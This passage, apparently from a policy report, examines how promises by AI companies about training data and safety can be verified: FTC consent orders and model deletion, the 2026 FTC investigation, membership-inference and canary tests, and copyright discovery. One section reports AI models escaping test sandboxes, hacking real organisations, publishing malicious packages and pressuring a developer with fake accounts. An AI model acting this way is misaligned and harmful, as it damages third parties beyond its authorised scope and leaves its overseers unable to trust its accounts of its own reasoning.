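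The Supreme Court let Slaughter's dismissal stand while it considered the case, and in June 2026 it ruled on the president's control over commissioners. By then the dismissals had already affected consent orders. Two Republicans had decided the Rytr case on a five-seat commission, and X addressed its petition to the same two. If commissioners can lose their jobs over a vote, a company under an order has a reason to lobby the White House as well as to satisfy its assessor. The same would apply to any orders from the FTC's current investigation of AI companies.

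Users have little protection if the FTC releases a company from its order. A company can ask an appeals court to review an order against it, but the law gives no similar right to the people whose data the order protects. If the FTC ended X's order, the assessments and the FTC's special power to demand documents would end too, though the agency could still investigate X under its general powers.

A court order is harder to undo than X's order, which can end without a judge's approval under Hixson's ruling. TikTok agreed in 2026 to pay $400 million to settle a children's privacy case, but $100 million of that depended on the lifting of a 2019 order, according to Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to approve the deal in September, even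 though the government had agreed to it.

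## The FTC and AI developers: model deletion orders and the 2026 investigation

In 2015 Everalbum launched Ever, an app for storing photos. The company told users that the app would recognise faces only if they switched on a feature called Friends, and that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, the FTC alleged that both statements were false because face recognition ran by default and Everalbum kept the photos indefinitely. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* adds that the company put facial data from the app into a separate face recognition product.

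Everalbum settled early in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two lawyers who analysed the settlement, thought it was the first to make a company delete technology it had developed with improperly obtained data, as well as the data itself. JOLT Digest reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction". He contrasted it with Facebook's $5 billion penalty and Google's $170 million settlement over children's data, which let both companies keep their algorithms. Everalbum paid no fine, so without the deletion requirement it would have kept the product and lost very little.

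### What Everalbum had to destroy and how it had to prove it

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum thirty days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within ninety days, the company also had to delete all face embeddings, the numbers that software computes from a face to recognise it, unless the user had expressly consented to them, and destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

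The words "in part" make this a strict rule. Everalbum would have to delete even a model that had learned mostly from licensed photos if some of Ever's photos had also gone into it. The FTC therefore doesn't have to argue over how much a particular set of photos contributed to a model, which would be very hard to settle. Everalbum could train new face recognition models on users' photos, but only after plainly telling those users, outside its privacy policy, and getting their express consent.

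The company had to send the FTC a written statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. If a law or court required it to keep some of the material, it had to say what it was keeping and why, and swear to the deletion later. It also had to keep the records needed to show it had complied. The FTC could demand those records, or further sworn reports, with ten days' notice. The order did not require an outside assessor.

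A sworn statement is stronger evidence than an ordinary certificate, such as the one Cambridge Analytica allegedly gave Facebook, because the person who signs it risks prosecution for lying. But an oath does little to prevent honest mistakes. The order did not require Everalbum to list its models or explain how it had traced users' photos into them. The company decided which models were affected, much as Google's managers had decided which controls PwC would test. If Everalbum's engineers had lost track of an early experiment, an executive could have sworn in good faith that the deletion was complete when it was not.

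Outsiders could check almost nothing. Users could not see whether their photos had been deleted. A business that bought the face recognition product might have noticed a new version, but it could not have told whether the new model derived from the old one. Deletion also destroys the best evidence, since nobody can test a model that no longer exists. An assessor could have listed every known copy before the deadline and searched the company's storage afterwards. This would still have missed any copy the company had left off the list, but it would have given the FTC something to compare with the sworn statement.

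### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

The OkCupid case also concerned photos and face recognition, but one company made the promise and another trained the models. In September 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, an AI company, nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data. No contract limited what Clarifai could do with the data. *The New York Times* made the transfer public in 2019, according to ID Tech Wire (2026). The FTC went to court in May 2022 to force OkCupid's owner, Match, to hand over documents, and settled the case on 30 March 2026.

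The settlement bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal data, as Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* explains. HaystackID reports that the order carries no fine and lasts twenty years, with record-keeping and reports to the FTC required for the first ten.

The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but Clarifai certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It gave the same assurance to Representative Lori Trahan's office. The public knows about the certificate because Reuters saw a copy.

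The evidence for Clarifai's deletion is weaker than for Everalbum's. Everalbum was under an order, so the FTC could inspect its records and seek penalties if it had failed to delete something. The OkCupid settlement is with the companies that gave the photos away, not with Clarifai. The deletion also came more than eleven years after the transfer, when any model Clarifai had trained early on would have been long out of date. The case shows that checking a promise about training data can require looking beyond the company that made it. An auditor with full access to OkCupid's systems would have found no face recognition model, and could have discovered the problem only by tracing the data after it left the company.

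### The FTC's two statements of 2024

In early 2024 the FTC published two statements about promises of this kind. The first concerned companies that host AI models and sell access to them, which is most of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The FTC warned that such a company may break the law if it promises not to train its models on customers' data and then does so, "be it directly or through workarounds". This applies wherever the company makes the promise, including in advertising or on an online marketplace. Leaving out an important fact can be as serious as making a false statement. The FTC's example was Everalbum, whose claim about switching on face recognition had been true only for users in some places.

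The statement also mentioned model deletion as a remedy, citing a 2023 case over Amazon's retention of children's Alexa voice recordings. The threat is much greater for a developer of large language models than it was for Everalbum. If the FTC used the same "in whole or in part" wording, a developer could have to delete a very expensive model because a modest quantity of customer conversations was used to train it. This is a powerful deterrent if developers believe the threat, but they may doubt that the FTC would order the deletion of a model that millions of people use. A developer that does believe it also has a strong reason to hide a mistake.

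The second statement dealt with companies that change their promises. JD Supra quotes its central warning, that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using consumers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. This applies less clearly to safety policies, which AI developers also revise often, because a developer that loosens the conditions for releasing its next model is not reusing anything customers gave it under the old policy.

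It is unclear whether the FTC's current leadership endorses either statement, but neither had the force of a rule. FTC staff wrote the first to explain how existing law applied to AI companies, and that law has not changed. The agency's OkCupid settlement, reached under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, relies on the same idea that a company deceives people when it promises to protect their data and then gives it to an AI developer.

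### The models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI models had entered real companies' computer systems during tests. Developers measure a model's hacking ability before release by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the safeguards that customers get, to see what the model can do without them. The test is then safe only if the model is kept away from real targets.

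| What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in mid-July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Three Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the internet during a British government test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August |
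| A Meta model entered another company's systems | Meta, 5 August |
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January | Anthropic, September |

*Episode II*, an account by the security researcher Beardslee, gives the order of events in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within two days, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Unlike Hugging Face, the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not detected anything.

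In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's automated defences removed the program, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI about the incident.

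The British case was the only one of the five incidents that an outside tester reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running its own test and had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. The institute could report the incident because it had run the test and held the records. It and Anthropic saw the same behaviour but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, but so could the models' awareness that they were being tested.

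Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. An error by a testing partner had given its model internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It is less clear whether Meta volunteered the information. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* says the company revealed the breach, whereas ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) says a spokesperson confirmed it.

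Anthropic deserves credit for publishing incidents that the victims had missed, but its first account was incomplete and partly wrong. In August it was assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it noticed that its search had skipped a set of test runs containing the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders have to trust that this larger search was complete. Still, Anthropic found the gap in its own review because it had to show the records to someone else.

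Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that the internet they could reach was part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

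### The subpoenas and the demands for testimony

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks of their products, after the *New York Post* broke the story the same day. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that METR is also under investigation.

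On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it can issue before making any accusation. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each is more than fifty pages long. They cover documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The source expected the FTC to send demands to other AI organisations too.

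Together, those documents suggest how the FTC might build a case. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer has not thereby deceived a consumer, but if a developer told customers that it tested its models in sealed environments while its staff knew of leaks, the FTC could allege deception by comparing the advertisement with the incident report. The assessors of Google and Twitter never had to make that comparison. The agency could also argue that careless testing is an unfair practice, which would not require a false statement but would require showing substantial harm to consumers.

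On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). That day, Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors ahead of a stock market listing. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. Neither company had responded when Walker asked for comment in September. The FTC does not appear to have announced any charges or findings since the October demands.

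### What compelled documents can establish

An FTC investigation has clear advantages over a biennial assessment as a way of checking a company's promises. The FTC writes its own questions, takes no fee from the company, can question executives under oath and can ask a court to enforce its demands. It questioned Twitter executives under the special terms of an order, but its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic relies on its ordinary powers, which also apply to companies that have never signed a consent order.

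The amount of material is a problem. Anthropic needed its own model to search its test records, and its first search missed an incident. An agency with a small staff would have to either choose which records to request or rely on the company's searches. If it relied on the searches, it would repeat any mistakes in them.

Documents may also be the wrong evidence for some questions. In the records of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly states that it is in a simulation, so an investigator who read only those records could easily have accepted Anthropic's July explanation. Anthropic changed its mind partly because it reran the model from points within the incident and altered the evidence the model saw. The model mostly kept attacking even when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. An outsider would need access to the model as well as the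 records to check that finding.

METR may therefore learn more about these incidents than the FTC does. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. In July the company also said it was discussing access to the models. But Anthropic is granting this access voluntarily, and any extension needs both parties' agreement, whereas the FTC can demand information without the company's consent. The two inquiries could complement each other, except that METR is itself a subject of the FTC's investigation. If the agency demands METR's files, developers may become more careful about what they let outside evaluators see.

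Compelled documents also tend to arrive late. The OkCupid settlement came almost seven years after the newspaper report, and part of that time was spent on a court fight over documents. The AI investigation has moved faster, but it covers tests that are already over. It can establish what a developer knew and when, but it cannot stop a badly isolated test from starting. The Trump administration tried to address the delay separately in October, when its Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately.

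The public sees very little of this. The law exempts documents that the FTC obtains through such demands from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders cannot get even heavily redacted copies, as EPIC did with PwC's reports. Most of what they know about the contents of the October demands comes from one anonymous source. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since the files may describe security weaknesses and the FTC has not accused the companies of anything. But because of it, customers cannot use the files to check whether a developer kept its promises.

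The agency also decides whom to investigate and when to stop. Anthropic's complaint of disproportionate scrutiny is hard to assess from outside. OpenAI received a subpoena of similar length on the same day, which weakens the complaint, but only Anthropic was publicly named in the demands for testimony, which slightly supports it. Ferguson has said that unsafe AI systems should not be released, but he has also accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The president can now dismiss members of his commission more easily, and the commission has already dropped one AI order, against Rytr, on its own initiative.

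If the FTC finds that a company made a false promise, it will probably seek a consent order, and its complaint would give the public a first account of the evidence. If it closes the investigation without bringing a case, it does not have to publish what it found, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers may never learn whether the documents supported the companies' promises.

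## Testing from outside whether particular data was used in training

A customer who doubts a developer's no-training promise can query the finished model but, unlike the FTC, cannot demand the developer's files. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Unlike a biennial assessment, it does not depend on what the company chooses to show. But for ordinary documents and large language models, the signal is usually too weak to prove whether a document was used.

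### Loss and error rates

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token, averaged over the text. The loss is about 0.69 if every correct token had a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if each had a probability of one tenth. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a model tends to have a lower loss on text it was trained on than on similar text it wasn't.

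A low loss on its own isn't evidence of training, because some text is easy to predict. A model may predict a standard contract clause well without having seen that particular contract. The tester therefore compares the loss on the suspect item with the loss on items known to be unseen, and flags an item as training data if its loss falls below a set threshold.

Suppose the test flags 300 of 1,000 documents that were in the training data and 50 of 1,000 that were not. Its true positive rate is 30% and its false positive rate is 5%. Moving the threshold changes both rates, so researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. The AUC is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random training document than to a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

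When a test is used to accuse a developer of training on particular data, its false positive rate matters most. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report how many training items a test finds when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unseen ones, rather than its average accuracy. Most earlier tests did badly by that measure. The paper's method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), was ten times as powerful as earlier tests at low false positive rates. It trains many "reference" models, some with the item being tested and some without, and compares the suspect model's loss on that item with the losses of each group to see which it resembles more.

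### Early results on language models

Tests that had worked on small models largely failed on language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried existing tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. All the models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers knew what was in the training data. In most settings the tests did barely better than random guessing.

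Duan and colleagues gave two reasons. The models had made only a few passes over a huge training dataset, so any one document left little trace. A document outside the training data may also share many passages with documents inside it, which blurred the line between seen and unseen text.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described how this second problem might arise in court. In their scenario, an auditor presents a membership test to a judge as proof that a company trained on sensitive data. The company then runs the same test on very similar items that it never trained on, and the test flags many of those too. The auditor may have shown that the model learned from material of that kind, but not that it learned from the item in dispute.

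Results also varied with the type of text. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a simple loss test on a model trained on the Pile had an AUC of 0.51 for biomedical papers, 0.53 for posts on the forum Hacker News, and 0.81 for computer code from GitHub. However, a "blind" baseline, which ignores the model and looks only at the text, scored 0.79 on the GitHub code. Most of the loss test's apparent success there therefore came from differences between the training and non-training code, although the test found many more training items than the baseline at a strict threshold.

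### Tests that detected dates

The same mistake explains several reported successes. Researchers who study a commercial model usually don't know what it was trained on, so many of them treated articles published before its training cutoff as training data and later articles as unseen. Some tests reached an AUC of about 0.8 this way. But the later articles described later events, and a model is worse at predicting text about unfamiliar events. The tests could succeed by distinguishing old articles from new ones, even if the model had trained on none of them.

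Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, illustrate the problem by comparing articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. For example, a reader can date a 2023 article about a Chinese balloon over North America from its first sentence.

An obvious fix is to compare documents published closer together in time. Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers posted in the month before a model's cutoff with papers posted in the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias but find it of little practical use, because it can test only documents published just before the cutoff. If the developer collected data from that source a year earlier, none of those documents would be in the training data, even if older ones were. The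 stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include material from after the official date.

Their more basic objection is that testing other documents on the one existing model doesn't measure the false positive rate a judge would want. That rate is the chance that this test would flag this document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model many times without the document. Suppose a model trained without a certain poem would still have a low loss on it half the time, by luck, but would always have a high loss on every comparison poem. The false positive rate estimated from the comparison poems would be zero, while the true rate for the disputed poem would be 50%.

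### Dataset inference

A newspaper or large customer with thousands of documents can test whether a developer used the collection as a whole. This method, called dataset inference, combines weak evidence from many documents. A test with an AUC of 0.53 is nearly useless for one document. With 1,000 suspect documents and 1,000 unseen ones, the same difference would put the two average scores about 2.4 standard errors apart, assuming the scores follow a bell curve and the documents are independent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in a hundred.

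Bias accumulates in the same way. If the unseen documents are slightly harder to predict for any reason other than being unseen, a large enough collection will make that difference statistically significant, even if the model was not trained on the documents being tested. Dataset inference therefore needs a better comparison set than a test on one document does.

Maini and colleagues proposed comparing a model's loss on a newspaper's published articles with its loss on unpublished drafts of them. If the loss is much lower on the published versions, the model presumably trained on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, which could by itself lower the loss. Publication also changes what other people write. In Zhang and colleagues' hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him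 Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries about him. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels, even if the developer had removed every page of them from the training data.

### The strongest tests so far

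These failures left open whether the tests were badly designed or the signal was too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by giving the tester almost every advantage. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of up to 100 million examples and trained each model on a random half. Seen and unseen text therefore differed only by chance, which removed the problem with dates.

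They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models against models of different sizes. Each model was trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, as is common in large training runs.

| Parameters in the tested model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

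The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More computing power would not have helped much, since doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to test, so the results are a poor guide to much larger commercial models.

Repetition made a larger difference. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on one pass through a dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. Training on two passes through half of that dataset, which kept the total amount of text the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. Text the model saw late in training also tended to be easier to detect.

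Hayes and colleagues knew the training recipe, controlled the data and could train the reference models. An outsider has few of these advantages. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) considers the more realistic case of an auditor who has one deployed model and cannot train any others. This auditor must rely on the model's loss or confidence on the item. The 2025 results suggest a limit on how well such weaker methods can do under similar conditions, and that limit is too low to support an accusation that a typical document was used in training.

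### Canaries and the rank test

All these tests lack a comparison set that differs from the suspect item only by chance. Nobody can build one for a document that already exists, but a data owner can create one in advance by planting a canary, a random string whose appearance in a model shows that someone used the data.

Suppose a website owner generates 1,000 random strings of the same length by the same process. The owner picks one at random, hides it in a web page where human readers won't see it, and keeps the other 999 secret. After a developer releases a new model, the owner measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

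If the model never trained on the page, the published string is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it ranks r-th or better is r/1,000. That is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the developer did not use the data. First place gives 0.001, thirtieth place gives 0.03, and four-hundredth place gives 0.4, which is no evidence that the developer used the data.

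Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If the owner draws the canary at random from N strings, and the model does not depend on the draw, then accusing the developer whenever the canary ranks k-th or better gives a false positive rate of at most k/N. This follows because, for any fixed model, no more than k strings can occupy the top k places. The bound holds for a model of any size, however it ranks the strings. The owner does not need to retrain the model or know anything about the rest of its training data.

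The result depends on the string being drawn fairly and on the draw affecting nothing except which string is published. A memorable slogan would not work, because other people might repeat it. The owner should also deposit the full list and the chosen string with a neutral party before publishing the page. Otherwise, the developer could object that the owner looked at the ranking first and then claimed to have published the top-ranked string.

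Even a valid test produces false alarms if enough people run it. If 1,000 customers each used a list of 1,000 strings to test a developer that hadn't trained on their data, on average one would see their canary ranked first, and the chance of at least one such result would be 63%. A regulator collecting complaints would have to ask how many customers had run tests and found nothing. A longer list makes false alarms less likely, because ranking first among a million strings gives a p-value of one in a million.

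*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes the same basic method as a way to audit privacy. The tester puts some random strings into the training data and withholds others as references. This is easy for a developer testing its own model, but an outsider's test works only if the strings are still in the data after the developer has processed it for training.

Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of proof. A data owner can watermark a large body of text, using a secret random key to favour certain words, then check whether the model's writing favours them too. This can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. A tester can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which it would almost never do by chance. The copyright lawsuits against AI developers have relied on this second kind of proof, but it exists only where a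 model has memorised text almost word for word.

### A canary in a customer's chats

A business customer, such as a law firm, could use the rank test to check a promise not to train on its conversations. The firm would paste one of its 1,000 strings into a chat, then run the test on the developer's next model. Private chats suit the test better than web pages because nobody else sees the string and no crawler can pick it up. If the string ranked first, the firm would have good evidence that its chat had reached the training data, but it would still have to rule out permitted routes, such as a colleague's opt-in or a personal account with different terms.

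But the firm will probably get no signal even if the developer broke its promise. Each training step adjusts the model slightly to fit a batch of text, so a string that appears once contributes to only one of a vast number of small adjustments, and later ones can undo it. Nothing else in the data reinforces a random string the way other sentences about a well-known fact reinforce each other. The rise in AUC that Hayes and colleagues found when a model saw text twice shows how much a single repetition can matter.

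The firm could paste the string into hundreds of chats, but developers look for duplicates. According to the *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in the authors' case against Anthropic, the company had realised that training on several copies of one book made a model memorise it and perform worse, so it had reason to identify duplicates. A developer might also remove random-looking strings as junk, or train on chat summaries that kept what customers knew but omitted the canary.

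Another difficulty is that the firm can't calculate the loss through a service that returns only written answers, because the calculation requires the probability that the model gives to each token of a text the firm supplies. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this situation. For a canary, the firm could enter the first half of the string and see whether the model completes it. But that works only if the model has memorised the string almost perfectly, while a loss test could detect much weaker memorisation. A developer can also filter the answers so that a model which has memorised the string never displays it.

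A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that the chat was not used in training. Suppose the test would flag 5% of developers who trained on the chat and 0.1% of those who did not. If the firm initially puts the probability of a breach at 50%, a positive result raises it to 98%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 49%.

Some training methods make detection harder by design. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training to limit how much any single item can affect a model. Its main setting is a number called epsilon, and no membership test can have a true positive rate more than e^epsilon times its false positive rate. With an epsilon of 1, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate could catch at most 0.27% of the items that were used in training. A developer could use this method to protect people's privacy and still break a promise not to train on their chats,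 and the canary would almost never reveal it.

The firm also cannot test a model that the developer never released. Outside tests can sometimes detect that a developer used particular data, but they cannot certify that it did not. A verifier needs the developer's records for that, either through proofs that the developer helps to produce or through a court order.

### Inspecting Anthropic's books

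In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. The case concerned copyright rather than a broken promise, but their lawyers had to answer the same factual question about what the company had collected and trained on, and the lawsuit allowed them to investigate it.

The two sides agreed on the terms in February 2025 in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The authors' lawyers and experts would work in a locked room at Anthropic's San Francisco office, or another secure place the company chose, on a computer with no internet connection. Anthropic would provide a directory of the training data and basic search software, and would install other reasonable tools on request. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a daily log, and could not bring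 in phones or cameras. They could take notes but not copy the data into them. To take an extract away, they had to save it in a special folder, and Anthropic had five business days to hand it over or object. A judge would decide any dispute the two sides could not settle.

These conditions favour the company in many small ways, but they gave the authors far better access than PwC appears to have used at Google or Facebook. The inspectors could search the data itself. Because the authors had chosen them, the inspectors also had strong reason to look for violations, unlike an assessor hoping to keep the company as a client.

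The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) reports evidence that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It copied selections from all three collections into its models' training data mixes. The plaintiffs' expert traced individual titles and found, for example, five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

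Both sides identified books using catalogue records, ISBNs, and hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file or a passage of text. Matching hashes indicate matching text, and a looser comparison can also find near matches. A verifier with the same access could use hashes to search for a customer's conversations, without the statistical uncertainty of a membership test.

An outside test could not have established most of this. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had kept books it never used for training, which leave no trace in any model. Testing for the books it did use would also have been difficult. Alsup accepted for the purposes of his ruling that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, but Anthropic had put filters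 around Claude, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

Even so, the inspection left gaps. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing which data had gone into which models, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled. The company also said it could not count all the copies it had made for training. Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic and not the other way around", because Anthropic had the information and bore the burden of proving its defence. If a company withholds a document from an FTC assessor, the assessor can report the gap or resign, as EY did at Twitter, but, unlike a judge, cannot decide the disputed point against the company.

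Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A different judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. The count is far below the seven million copies because many were duplicates and because Alsup had limited the class to books that came from the two larger pirate libraries and had standard identifying numbers and timely copyright registrations.

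Evidence from the authors' case also became available to others. In a separate case, *Concord Music v Anthropic* (2025), a court ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the unredacted briefs from the authors' case, apart from some personal information, and the text and catalogue data from the two larger libraries. The judge also controls how much the public can read. In its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided what would remain secret in the authors' case, starting from the public's right to know what happens in court.

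Developers can still influence who inspects. Artists suing Stability AI and other image-generation companies wanted to show confidential material to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. The companies objected because Zhao had developed tools that alter images so that they damage models trained on them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sarah Andersen asks Judge Orrick to reverse Magistrate Judge Cisneros ruling*, 2025). A magistrate judge agreed with the companies (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao*, 2025), and the artists asked the district judge to overturn the decision. The companies' concern was reasonable, but people who study how to resist AI training are also among those best able to recognise evidence of it in a dataset.

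### The New York Times and OpenAI's datasets

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its search of the training data has been slower and more bitter. OpenAI gave the *Times* and other newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search for their articles. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by 14 November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the newspapers could no longer tell where in the training data their articles had appeared.

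In a letter to the court, described in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers for the loss. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* disputes this. It says the *Times* asked for a change to the machine's settings, which wiped the folders on a temporary drive. It adds that the newspaper should not have been using that drive for storage and only needed to run its searches again. Whoever was at fault, an inspector who works on the company's computer can lose weeks of work through one mistake. An independent copy of the search results would have prevented most of the damage.

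The scope of the search also caused disputes. In the related case that book authors brought against OpenAI, the company had already produced two datasets from LibGen, but for a further dataset it offered only documents of at least 20,000 words. The plaintiffs argued that this would not reveal every infringement, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce the rest, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The plaintiffs noticed this gap in advance, whereas the Upromise assessor left out a whole toolbar and nobody corrected the omission for years.

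The newspapers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers as well as the training data, since the answers might show the model repeating articles. OpenAI says they first asked for 1.4 billion private conversations. The court ordered the company to provide 20 million, which it did after removing or masking personal details and restricting how the newspapers could copy them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of answers from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. Later answers could hide what the model had memorised, because they would reflect how well the filter worked.

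Inspection has a serious privacy drawback. OpenAI had to show its opponents those 20 million conversations, though the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A verifier checking a no-training promise would face a similar problem, because searching a dataset for customers' chats requires access to the chats. Comparing hashes could reduce the exposure, since the verifier would not have to read most of the text.

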